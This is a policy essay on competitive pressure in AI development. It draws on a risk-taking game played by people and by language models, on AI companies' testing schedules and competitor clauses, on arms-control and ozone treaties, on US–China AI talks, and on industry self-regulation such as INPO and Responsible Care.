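Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected the 90% group to be more cautious than the 60% group, and people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The results from the 338 participants in the main analysis supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in the 60% and 90% groups both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

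The payoffs help explain why a maximum setback risk of 90% did not deter people more. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize, with a 10% chance of a setback. This raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99 points, so playing Unsafe occasionally was tempting even in the most dangerous group.

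When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players seemed to respond to each other. In one analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. But some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for these differences, the estimated effect was less than half as large, and the evidence for it was somewhat weaker (p = 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

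The evidence for the finding in the title, that participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, is even weaker. The effect is clearest after rounds in which both players chose Safe, when being one step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. That result is statistically significant if the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that averages over both players' choices in the previous round, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because playing Unsafe is how they got ahead.

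The bigger limitation is that every participant had a rival. The experiment varied the danger but not the competition, so it can't show that competition makes people less careful. A comparison group playing for the same prize without an opponent would have helped test this.

A game with small stakes like this one can show whether people respond to a rival's choices under rules that the researchers control. It is poor evidence of how strongly a chief executive would respond with billions of dollars at stake, employees who might object, and a rival they could phone. The players also could not harm anyone outside the game, because a setback only cost the winner money.

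### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, a much larger shift than people showed.

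The models reacted differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. Instructions made much more difference. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Pham and colleagues also varied the number of players, which comes closer to varying the amount of competition. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as players were added, though adding players also changed the payoffs, so the test did not isolate the effect of competition.

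It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model that loses track of the race may seem to be responding to a rival when it is responding to the prompt's wording. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

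### Testing times and competitor clauses

The evidence about AI companies themselves consists mostly of schedules and written policies. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

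Both explanations could be true. The biologists in Hill and Stein's survey planned to save a lot of time while dropping few checks, so a shorter schedule doesn't prove that care fell by the same amount. But a cut from six months to a week is far larger than a cut from 17 months to 11, and some dangers may take longer than a week to find no matter how efficient the tests are.

Safety reports have also sometimes come late. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling that release experimental, and did not publish a safety report on it until some weeks later. People were therefore using the model before outsiders could read about its tests. The delay does not show that Google skipped any tests, or that it would have published sooner without competitors.

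Written policies are better evidence about causes, because companies sometimes name their rivals in them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's February 2026 policy change, which Cravath described, also made some of the company's restraint depend on its position relative to rivals.

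There is a reasonable case for such clauses when safety is a weakest-link problem, because one company's extra care may be wasted. But one careless developer can then lead several companies to loosen their rules. Each company also decides for itself whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial reason to decide that they aren't.

The clauses show that both companies planned to let competitors affect their precautions, but not that either has released a less safe model as a result. A company that wanted looser rules for other reasons could also cite its competitors as the reason.

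A stronger test would follow Hill and Stein and compare how thoroughly the same company tests similar models when it expects a rival to release soon and when it doesn't. Companies have the launch dates and internal records to do this. If they tested just as briefly when they expected no rival release, impatient investors or confidence in their own models would be a more likely cause of the brief testing than the race.

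## What agreements between states show

If competition makes companies less careful, a rule that binds all of them might help. The fourth step of the argument is that such rules have worked elsewhere and should work for AI. States have tried for decades to bind each other over weapons and pollution, so their treaties are a good test of this claim. But a successful treaty is a useful precedent only if the states faced incentives similar to those of AI companies, and if whatever changed the states' incentives could also change the companies'.

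### Superpowers that misread each other

Researchers usually modeled the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, challenged that model by surveying the US Senate and a group of people who stood in for the Soviet political elite. The answers suggested that each side liked mutual disarmament best but thought the other would rather arm alone. Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. In the fuller definition that Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gives, each side also wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms. These invented payoffs fit the definition:

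| Outcome | What it is worth to a side | What its rival thinks it is worth to that side |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| This side arms alone | 2 | 3 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| This side disarms alone | 0 | 0 |

Both sides have the payoffs of a stag hunt, but each thinks its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each therefore expects the other to arm whatever happens, and arms too, since that gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Each then takes the other's new weapons as proof that its belief was right.

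The surveys are only moderate evidence that this is what happened. A senator risks little by telling a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best, and stand-ins for Soviet leaders may not think like Soviet leaders. For the 1993 paper, Plous asked members of the Israeli Knesset and the Australian Parliament what the superpowers' leaders wanted, but they were outsiders and could only guess. Plous also accepted that the superpowers' real preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

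NIPP (2021), a US defense think tank, disputes a related idea, that the Soviet Union built weapons mainly in response to American ones and would have stopped if the Americans had. The history gives NIPP some support. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, and the Soviet Union overtook it a few years later and kept building until it had about 1,600. A country that keeps building after its rival stops might prefer to arm alone. But the Americans still had more warheads at the time, so Soviet leaders may have thought they were catching up.

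If the problem is misperception, one side can try to correct it by going first. Plous recommends a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. A country that wanted to arm while its rival disarmed would be unlikely to make such cuts, and the time limit caps the loss if the rival doesn't respond. George H. W. Bush took a similar step in September 1991, when he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The example is encouraging, but it isn't conclusive evidence that going first works, because the Soviet Union was falling apart by then and had its own reasons to bring those weapons home.

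American and Chinese leaders could be misreading each other about AI in the same way. But it is harder to make a convincing first move with AI, because a company's decision not to train a model can't be filmed the way workers cutting up a missile can.

### Limits that satellites could check

The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, which could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries responded by fitting several to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing.

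A limit on AI chips could have the same weakness. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a company does with them, so a treaty would probably limit chips. Developers would then work harder to get more out of each chip.

Later treaties achieved more. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They let each other's inspectors into their bases and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but the treaties are only part of the reason. Most of the fall came when the Cold War ended and neither government wanted so many weapons. Several of the treaties also didn't last. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and New START,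 the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

The superpowers also had little to gain from cheating. By the late 1960s, each could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, largely because submarines are hard to find. A hundred secret missiles would not have changed that, but effective missile defenses might have, so in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit defenses as well.

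The more a country could gain by cheating on a treaty, the more reliably inspectors must catch it. Suppose a country that is caught loses 1 unit because the treaty collapses. If undetected cheating would gain it 0.25 units, inspectors can deter it by catching more than 20% of violations. If the gain is 9 units, they must catch more than 90%. Secret AI development would be like the second case if a small lead could grow into permanent dominance, and closer to the first if rivals could catch up within months, as they have so far. People who think AI will be decisive therefore have more reason both to want a treaty and to doubt that inspections could support it.

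### Why countries joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and have eliminated about 98% of them.

The United States stood to gain from making the cuts whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Cass Sunstein's 2007 article *Of Montreal and Kyoto* cites official estimates that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would be about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined.

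Other countries had less to gain and more reason to let the Americans do the work. The treaty dealt with this partly by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and, later, in some products containing them. Scott Barrett has argued that this ban changed countries' incentives, and a small example illustrates how.

Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to cut CFCs. Cutting costs a country 3 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts therefore loses 2 from its own decision, although each would gain 7 if all ten cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the countries that agree to cut ban trade with those that don't, and each broken trading relationship costs both countries 1. If six countries have joined the agreement, a seventh loses 6 by staying out and 5 by joining (the original 2 plus 3 in lost trade with the countries still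 outside). So it joins, and the rest follow. If only five have joined, a sixth loses 5 by staying out and 6 by joining, so it stays out. The trade ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a tipping point at six members.

The real treaty helped countries past such a point by taking effect only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to go first. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to cover their costs.

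Substitutes also made joining much cheaper. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and was well placed to profit from them by selling the replacements.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gases of industrial countries, had few of these advantages. Sunstein cites estimates of a $325 billion cost to the United States and a $12 billion benefit. Whole economies ran on fossil fuels, and the alternatives were expensive at the time. The treaty had no trade ban. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later with a 30% penalty, but it could avoid this by refusing a later target or leaving the treaty. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew in 2011, and China had no limit.

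Both treaties dealt with damage to a shared atmosphere, and nearly every country took part in negotiating them. They differed mostly in what a country gained by joining and lost by staying out. So an AI treaty might need to offer members something outsiders can't get, such as access to advanced chips.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

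The Soviet Union joined at the start and expanded its weapons program anyway. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments began to learn the scale of the program when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

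The two superpowers had different incentives. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. It already had nuclear weapons, and it didn't want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap, deadly weapon. Soviet leaders seem to have thought a secret program was worth having even if the Americans kept their word. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which would make this partly another perceptual dilemma. Without inspectors, neither side had a good way to correct the other's mistaken beliefs.

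Inspections would have been difficult because even a small factory that makes vaccines can also make biological weapons. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose the trade secrets of its biotechnology companies. AI companies could raise both objections. The same data center can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and inspectors who learned how a company trained its models would know valuable trade secrets.

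How closely AI resembles biological weapons depends on the size of the projects that states would have to detect to enforce a treaty. A frontier training run needs an enormous number of chips and a lot of electricity, so for now it is more like a missile silo than a vaccine factory. If better methods let a small laboratory do the same work, a training run would be more like a vaccine factory.

### The wider record

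Famous treaties may not be typical. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarize the first systematic review of what treaties achieve, which covered 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance, where they worked consistently. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the Kyoto Protocol did worse than the trade and finance treaties, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labor.

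The finding about children should not carry much weight by itself, because almost every country has joined that convention and researchers have few non-members to compare with. The overall result is harder to dismiss, because governments tend to sign treaties they were already inclined to follow, which should make treaties look more effective than they are.

Trade treaties may do better because members can enforce them without a court. If one country raises its tariffs, the others can raise theirs, and they often want to anyway. A country can't easily punish another for jailing journalists by jailing its own journalists. In the other fields, a means of enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve a treaty's results. This fits the contrast between Montreal and Kyoto, and it counts against an AI agreement without a means of enforcement. However, the review's averages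 can't predict how a single treaty would do, especially one between two states that are each strong enough to retaliate.

### Knowing where the danger starts

Climate negotiators often talk about tipping points, beyond which damage would suddenly become much worse. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether fear of a tipping point makes people cooperate.

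In the experiment, each player in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips to a shared pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each player. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

When the threshold is 150 chips, the game is a stag hunt. The group can reach the threshold if each player gives 15 chips, and nobody then wants to hold back, because withholding one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. But nobody wants to give 15 chips if the others give none.

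If the threshold can lie anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, holding back one expensive chip raises the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. The player saves €1 and loses at most 20 cents on average, 15 from the added risk and 5 from the chip's payment, so a player always gains by holding the chip back. But each missing chip in that range costs the group of ten €2 in total, so the uncertainty has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all contributed.

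The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Barrett and Dannenberg describe cooperation as "virtually assured" when players knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how bad the disaster would be. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. In similar experiments, groups with an uncertain threshold pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged. They still did better than groups with no threshold.

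In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation fail. Theory predicts that players will succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their behavior did change sharply around this point. With the payoffs above, that level is reached when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide, so research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would be scientific progress but would not change anyone's decision.

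Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, or whether there is a sharp threshold. Experts disagree by proportionally far more than the 16 chips in 150 in the experiments. The experiments therefore give reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe will be enough to hold an agreement together. Negotiators could choose a limit, for example on the computing power used in a training run, but going slightly over it would probably not cause a disaster, so the treaty would have to penalize states that did.

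Like the participants in the AI race experiment, these players could not harm anyone outside the game.

### Comparing the conditions

AI has some of the conditions that helped earlier agreements and lacks others.

| Condition | Earlier cases | AI | Effect on the chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | The superpowers could answer each other's moves for decades | Frequent new models, until one side gains a lasting lead | Helps now, less later |
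| Visible damage | Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 | Hacking and lost jobs are visible, but loss of control might come without warning | Mostly hurts |
| Verification | Satellites counted missile silos, but nobody inspected Soviet biological plants | Inspectors can find data centers but can't easily tell what runs in them | Mixed |
| Substitutes | Companies soon had replacements for CFCs | Specialized tools can do some of the work | Mostly hurts |
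| Number of actors | Two superpowers, or nearly 200 countries | Two leading states and a few companies | Helps |
| Speed | Montreal came 13 years after the first scientific warning | The top model can change within weeks | Hurts |
| Harm to the builder | Nuclear war would destroy both sides | Builders share in extinction but escape many smaller harms | Helps for the worst risks only |

The small number of actors is the best reason for optimism. An agreement between two governments could cover most frontier AI development, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had to deal with every large economy. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Under a treaty, inspectors could track chips from the factory, much as they track uranium.

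This advantage may not last. Developers of open-weight models have been about four months behind the leaders, so if two countries paused for a year, others would have time to catch up unless the treaty covered them too. China is also trying to make its own chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy while China builds its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. Once China catches up, an agreement would have to cover two supply chains.

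Access to chips could also give countries a reason to join an agreement on AI, as the trade ban gave them a reason to join the Montreal Protocol, but current American policy doesn't use chips that way. A country outside the Protocol could end the ban on trade with it by joining, whereas China can't get the best American chips by agreeing to develop AI more carefully. Withholding them may therefore slow China down without giving it a reason to hold back.

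Substitutes are a bigger problem than the table suggests. Specialized tools may satisfy people who want better weather forecasts or new proteins, but they won't satisfy a government that wants to stay ahead of its rival. The ozone negotiators didn't face this problem, because no country cared about having more CFCs than its neighbor.

Slow negotiations make several other problems worse. In the RAND model, the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer, so it may have lost its force by the end of a ten-year negotiation. But governments can move quickly when both sides already want the result. The superpowers agreed on SALT I after less than three years of formal talks, and the 1991 cuts took days.

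The risk that AI will harm the state that builds it makes the AI race more like a stag hunt, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, but only for leaders who believe in that risk. Everyone believed that a nuclear explosion would be deadly, but leaders who doubt that people could lose control of AI won't get a safe demonstration of it.

These conditions don't rule out an agreement, but they suggest that it is most plausible while frontier AI still needs huge data centers, and that it should limit something inspectors can count. Waiting for clearer evidence of danger is risky because the chips and the number of actors may both become harder to control in the meantime.

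### The hotline and other steps in 2026

The United States and China took small steps in 2026. In September, Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to an incident channel and a regular dialogue. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

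*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. The White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new term.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. By mid-November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

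A hotline doesn't require anyone to slow down, which is why rivals can agree on one so easily. It is most useful against accidents and misreadings, which sustain a perceptual dilemma. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but took another nine years to agree on SALT I. Unlike a call about a stray missile, a warning about AI could reveal how much progress a country has made, and in Ding's model some of these warnings make the competitor speed up.

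Testing may be a better subject for talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If better tests persuaded both governments that the danger was real, the governments could move from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt without any change in the technology.

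Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work.

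Such a promise would be very hard to verify, since an officer who automatically approves every suggestion from a machine looks much like one who considers each suggestion first. But each government has its own reason to keep the promise, because neither wants software to start a war by mistake. That reason could weaken if armies found that waiting for a human made them lose battles. The promise also concerns how armies use AI and does nothing to slow its development.

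The United States and China are still competing to develop AI. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again to cover chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

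We can't tell from these positions which game the two leaders are in. A country that is behind has good reason to ask for coordination even if it would race given the chance, and one that is ahead has good reason to refuse. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Someone in a deadlock could take that view, and so could someone who thinks China would break any deal. To tell these apart, Plous would advise trying a small, temporary restraint and seeing whether the other side matches it.

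### Governments and their publics

Even a perfect treaty between two governments would settle only what those governments want. In the late 1950s, many people feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, traces of which had turned up in children's teeth. The 1963 test ban moved American, British and Soviet tests underground, which removed most of the fallout people had complained about. But the arms race continued, and the superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

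The Soviet government had signed a treaty that would have protected the people of Sverdlovsk, but it broke the treaty in secret and then lied to them about why their relatives had died. The conflict between the government and its citizens was at least as serious as the one between the superpowers. Foreign inspectors might have helped the citizens too, though that would not have been their job.

An AI treaty could also favor the states that write it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members promised never to acquire any. The United States and China could likewise agree to keep the most capable AI for themselves. That might well be safer than a race among twenty countries, but people elsewhere would have no say in the agreement.

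## When companies police themselves, and when they combine against the public

Companies can also bind each other through agreements, which have sometimes protected the public and sometimes harmed it. When all the companies in an industry act together, they behave a little like the merged company in the single-developer test. Cooperation should make them safer if rivalry was making them careless, but it may make them better at getting their way if their interests conflict with the public's.

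### Nuclear plants as hostages

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the owner lost the reactor and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King cite research showing that electric utilities' shares lost value. They also quote an industry leader's remark that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The title of Joseph Rees' book on what happened next, *Hostages of Each Other*, echoes that remark.

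The plants also insured each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. One operator's carelessness can now cost the others more than $150 million per reactor.

In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a model for oil drilling and described its inspections as of around 2010. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant, checking equipment and watching how people worked.

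INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s.

INPO kept these grades from the public, but it alerted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, to serious problems. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Insurers also put pressure on plants. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. That is one blogger's opinion,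 but Camacho (2026) also reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

The plants improved a great deal. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), the median number of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 7.3 in 1980 to zero in 2000, and the median capability factor, roughly the share of its maximum output that a plant is available to produce, rose from 62.7% to 91.1%. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025.

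The Nuclear Energy Institute represents the industry, but these changes are too large to be just good publicity. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and NRC inspections also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining.

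INPO also had an easier job than most industry bodies would. An emergency shutdown costs around $10 million even when nothing else goes wrong, so safer plants made more money. Utilities mostly served separate regions under price regulation, so they lost little by sharing what they learned.

This arrangement may be getting weaker. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are startups that compete with each other, and Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* that INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so that some of them will talk to it. The chair of the NRC has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's own safety culture. That culture developed under a strict regulator, so its past success is weak evidence that the regulator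 can do less.

Utilities were less careful where they had less to fear. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the government held off regulating coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, while utilities followed a voluntary plan. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO.

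### Chemical companies without an inspector

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation suffered everywhere. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

The main American trade association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The program had more than 100 management practices but no targets for cutting pollution. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, nobody had to check their reports, and the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the rules.

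King and Lenox tested the program with data on about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program started, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, so we can't be sure that joining made companies worse. But they found no sign that it made them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but mostly non-members sped up their improvement after 1990.

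King and Lenox blame opportunism. Dirty companies had the most to gain from the program's good name, and they could join without doing much. Membership also made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. And the companies had united to protect their reputation, which an association can do by changing what people think about pollution instead of reducing it. A fishing village can't solve overfishing this way, because publicity doesn't restore the fish stock.

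There is some evidence that the program protected the companies. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the program existed. This was good for shareholders, but it may have weakened the companies' reason to police each other.

The results for accidents look better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. But members had more accidents than non-members in the raw data, so the estimate depends on correcting for which companies chose to join. It is also only weakly statistically significant. A different method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents, less than a quarter as large.

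Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found no such benefit for pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimates that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Their paper on accidents, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, attributes the difference to who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs. Much of the pollution was legal, and cutting it required expensive equipment that mostly benefited other people. Because the companies and the program were the same in both cases, the comparison is some of the best evidence that self-policing works mainly on harms that cost the companies money.

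From 2005, members had to hire outside certifiers. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no detectable effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. Both studies could have missed small effects. The certifiers mainly checked how companies managed safety and pollution, and unlike the NRC, they couldn't close a plant.

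### Agreements not to be cleaner or more honest

In the 1950s, Los Angeles had some of the worst smog in the world, and cars caused much of it. American carmakers agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together. But a company that has to share its inventions can't use them to get ahead of its rivals, so it has less reason to invent.

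In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of using their cooperation since 1953 to delay pollution controls. If the accusation was true, the carmakers saved money and avoided the risk that one company's success would lead regulators to demand the same from all of them, while people in Los Angeles breathed the smog for longer.

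The carmakers settled that October without admitting anything or paying a fine. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement barred them from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. No court ruled on whether they had caused a delay, and the plaintiffs in a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, did not try to prove a specific delay. The history does make a delay plausible. The carmakers had said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964, California approved devices from independent suppliers, which made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers then fitted their own in time.

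The European Commission had better evidence against German carmakers, because the companies confessed. Between June 2009 and October 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. They also had an understanding that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes the Commission's Margrethe Vestager as saying that they had the technology to do so. This collusion was separate from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

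An example shows why they might want such an agreement. Suppose two carmakers each sell 50 cars at a profit of €1,000 per car. Better exhaust cleaning costs €200 per car. If only one company offers it, that company sells 80 cars and earns €64,000 instead of €50,000, while its rival sells 20. So both companies offer it, each still sells 50 cars, and each earns only €40,000. The carmakers are in a prisoner's dilemma where "defecting" means cleaning the exhaust. If they solve this coordination problem by agreeing not to offer the better cleaning, each earns €10,000 more, but everyone else breathes dirtier air.

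In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding over emissions. *Germany's car-makers hammered over emissions collusion* (Taylor, 2021) reports that Daimler would have owed another €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the others. The Commission deliberately puts cartel members in a prisoner's dilemma of their own by letting off the first company to confess. It did not have to measure how much cleaner the cars would have been without the collusion, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

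The tobacco companies did far more damage. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of most of the big American companies met at a hotel in New York. In January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They denied there was proof that cigarettes caused cancer, promised to put people's health first, and announced a joint research committee. Over the following decades, they used that committee and a joint lobbying group to make it seem unsettled whether smoking caused cancer.

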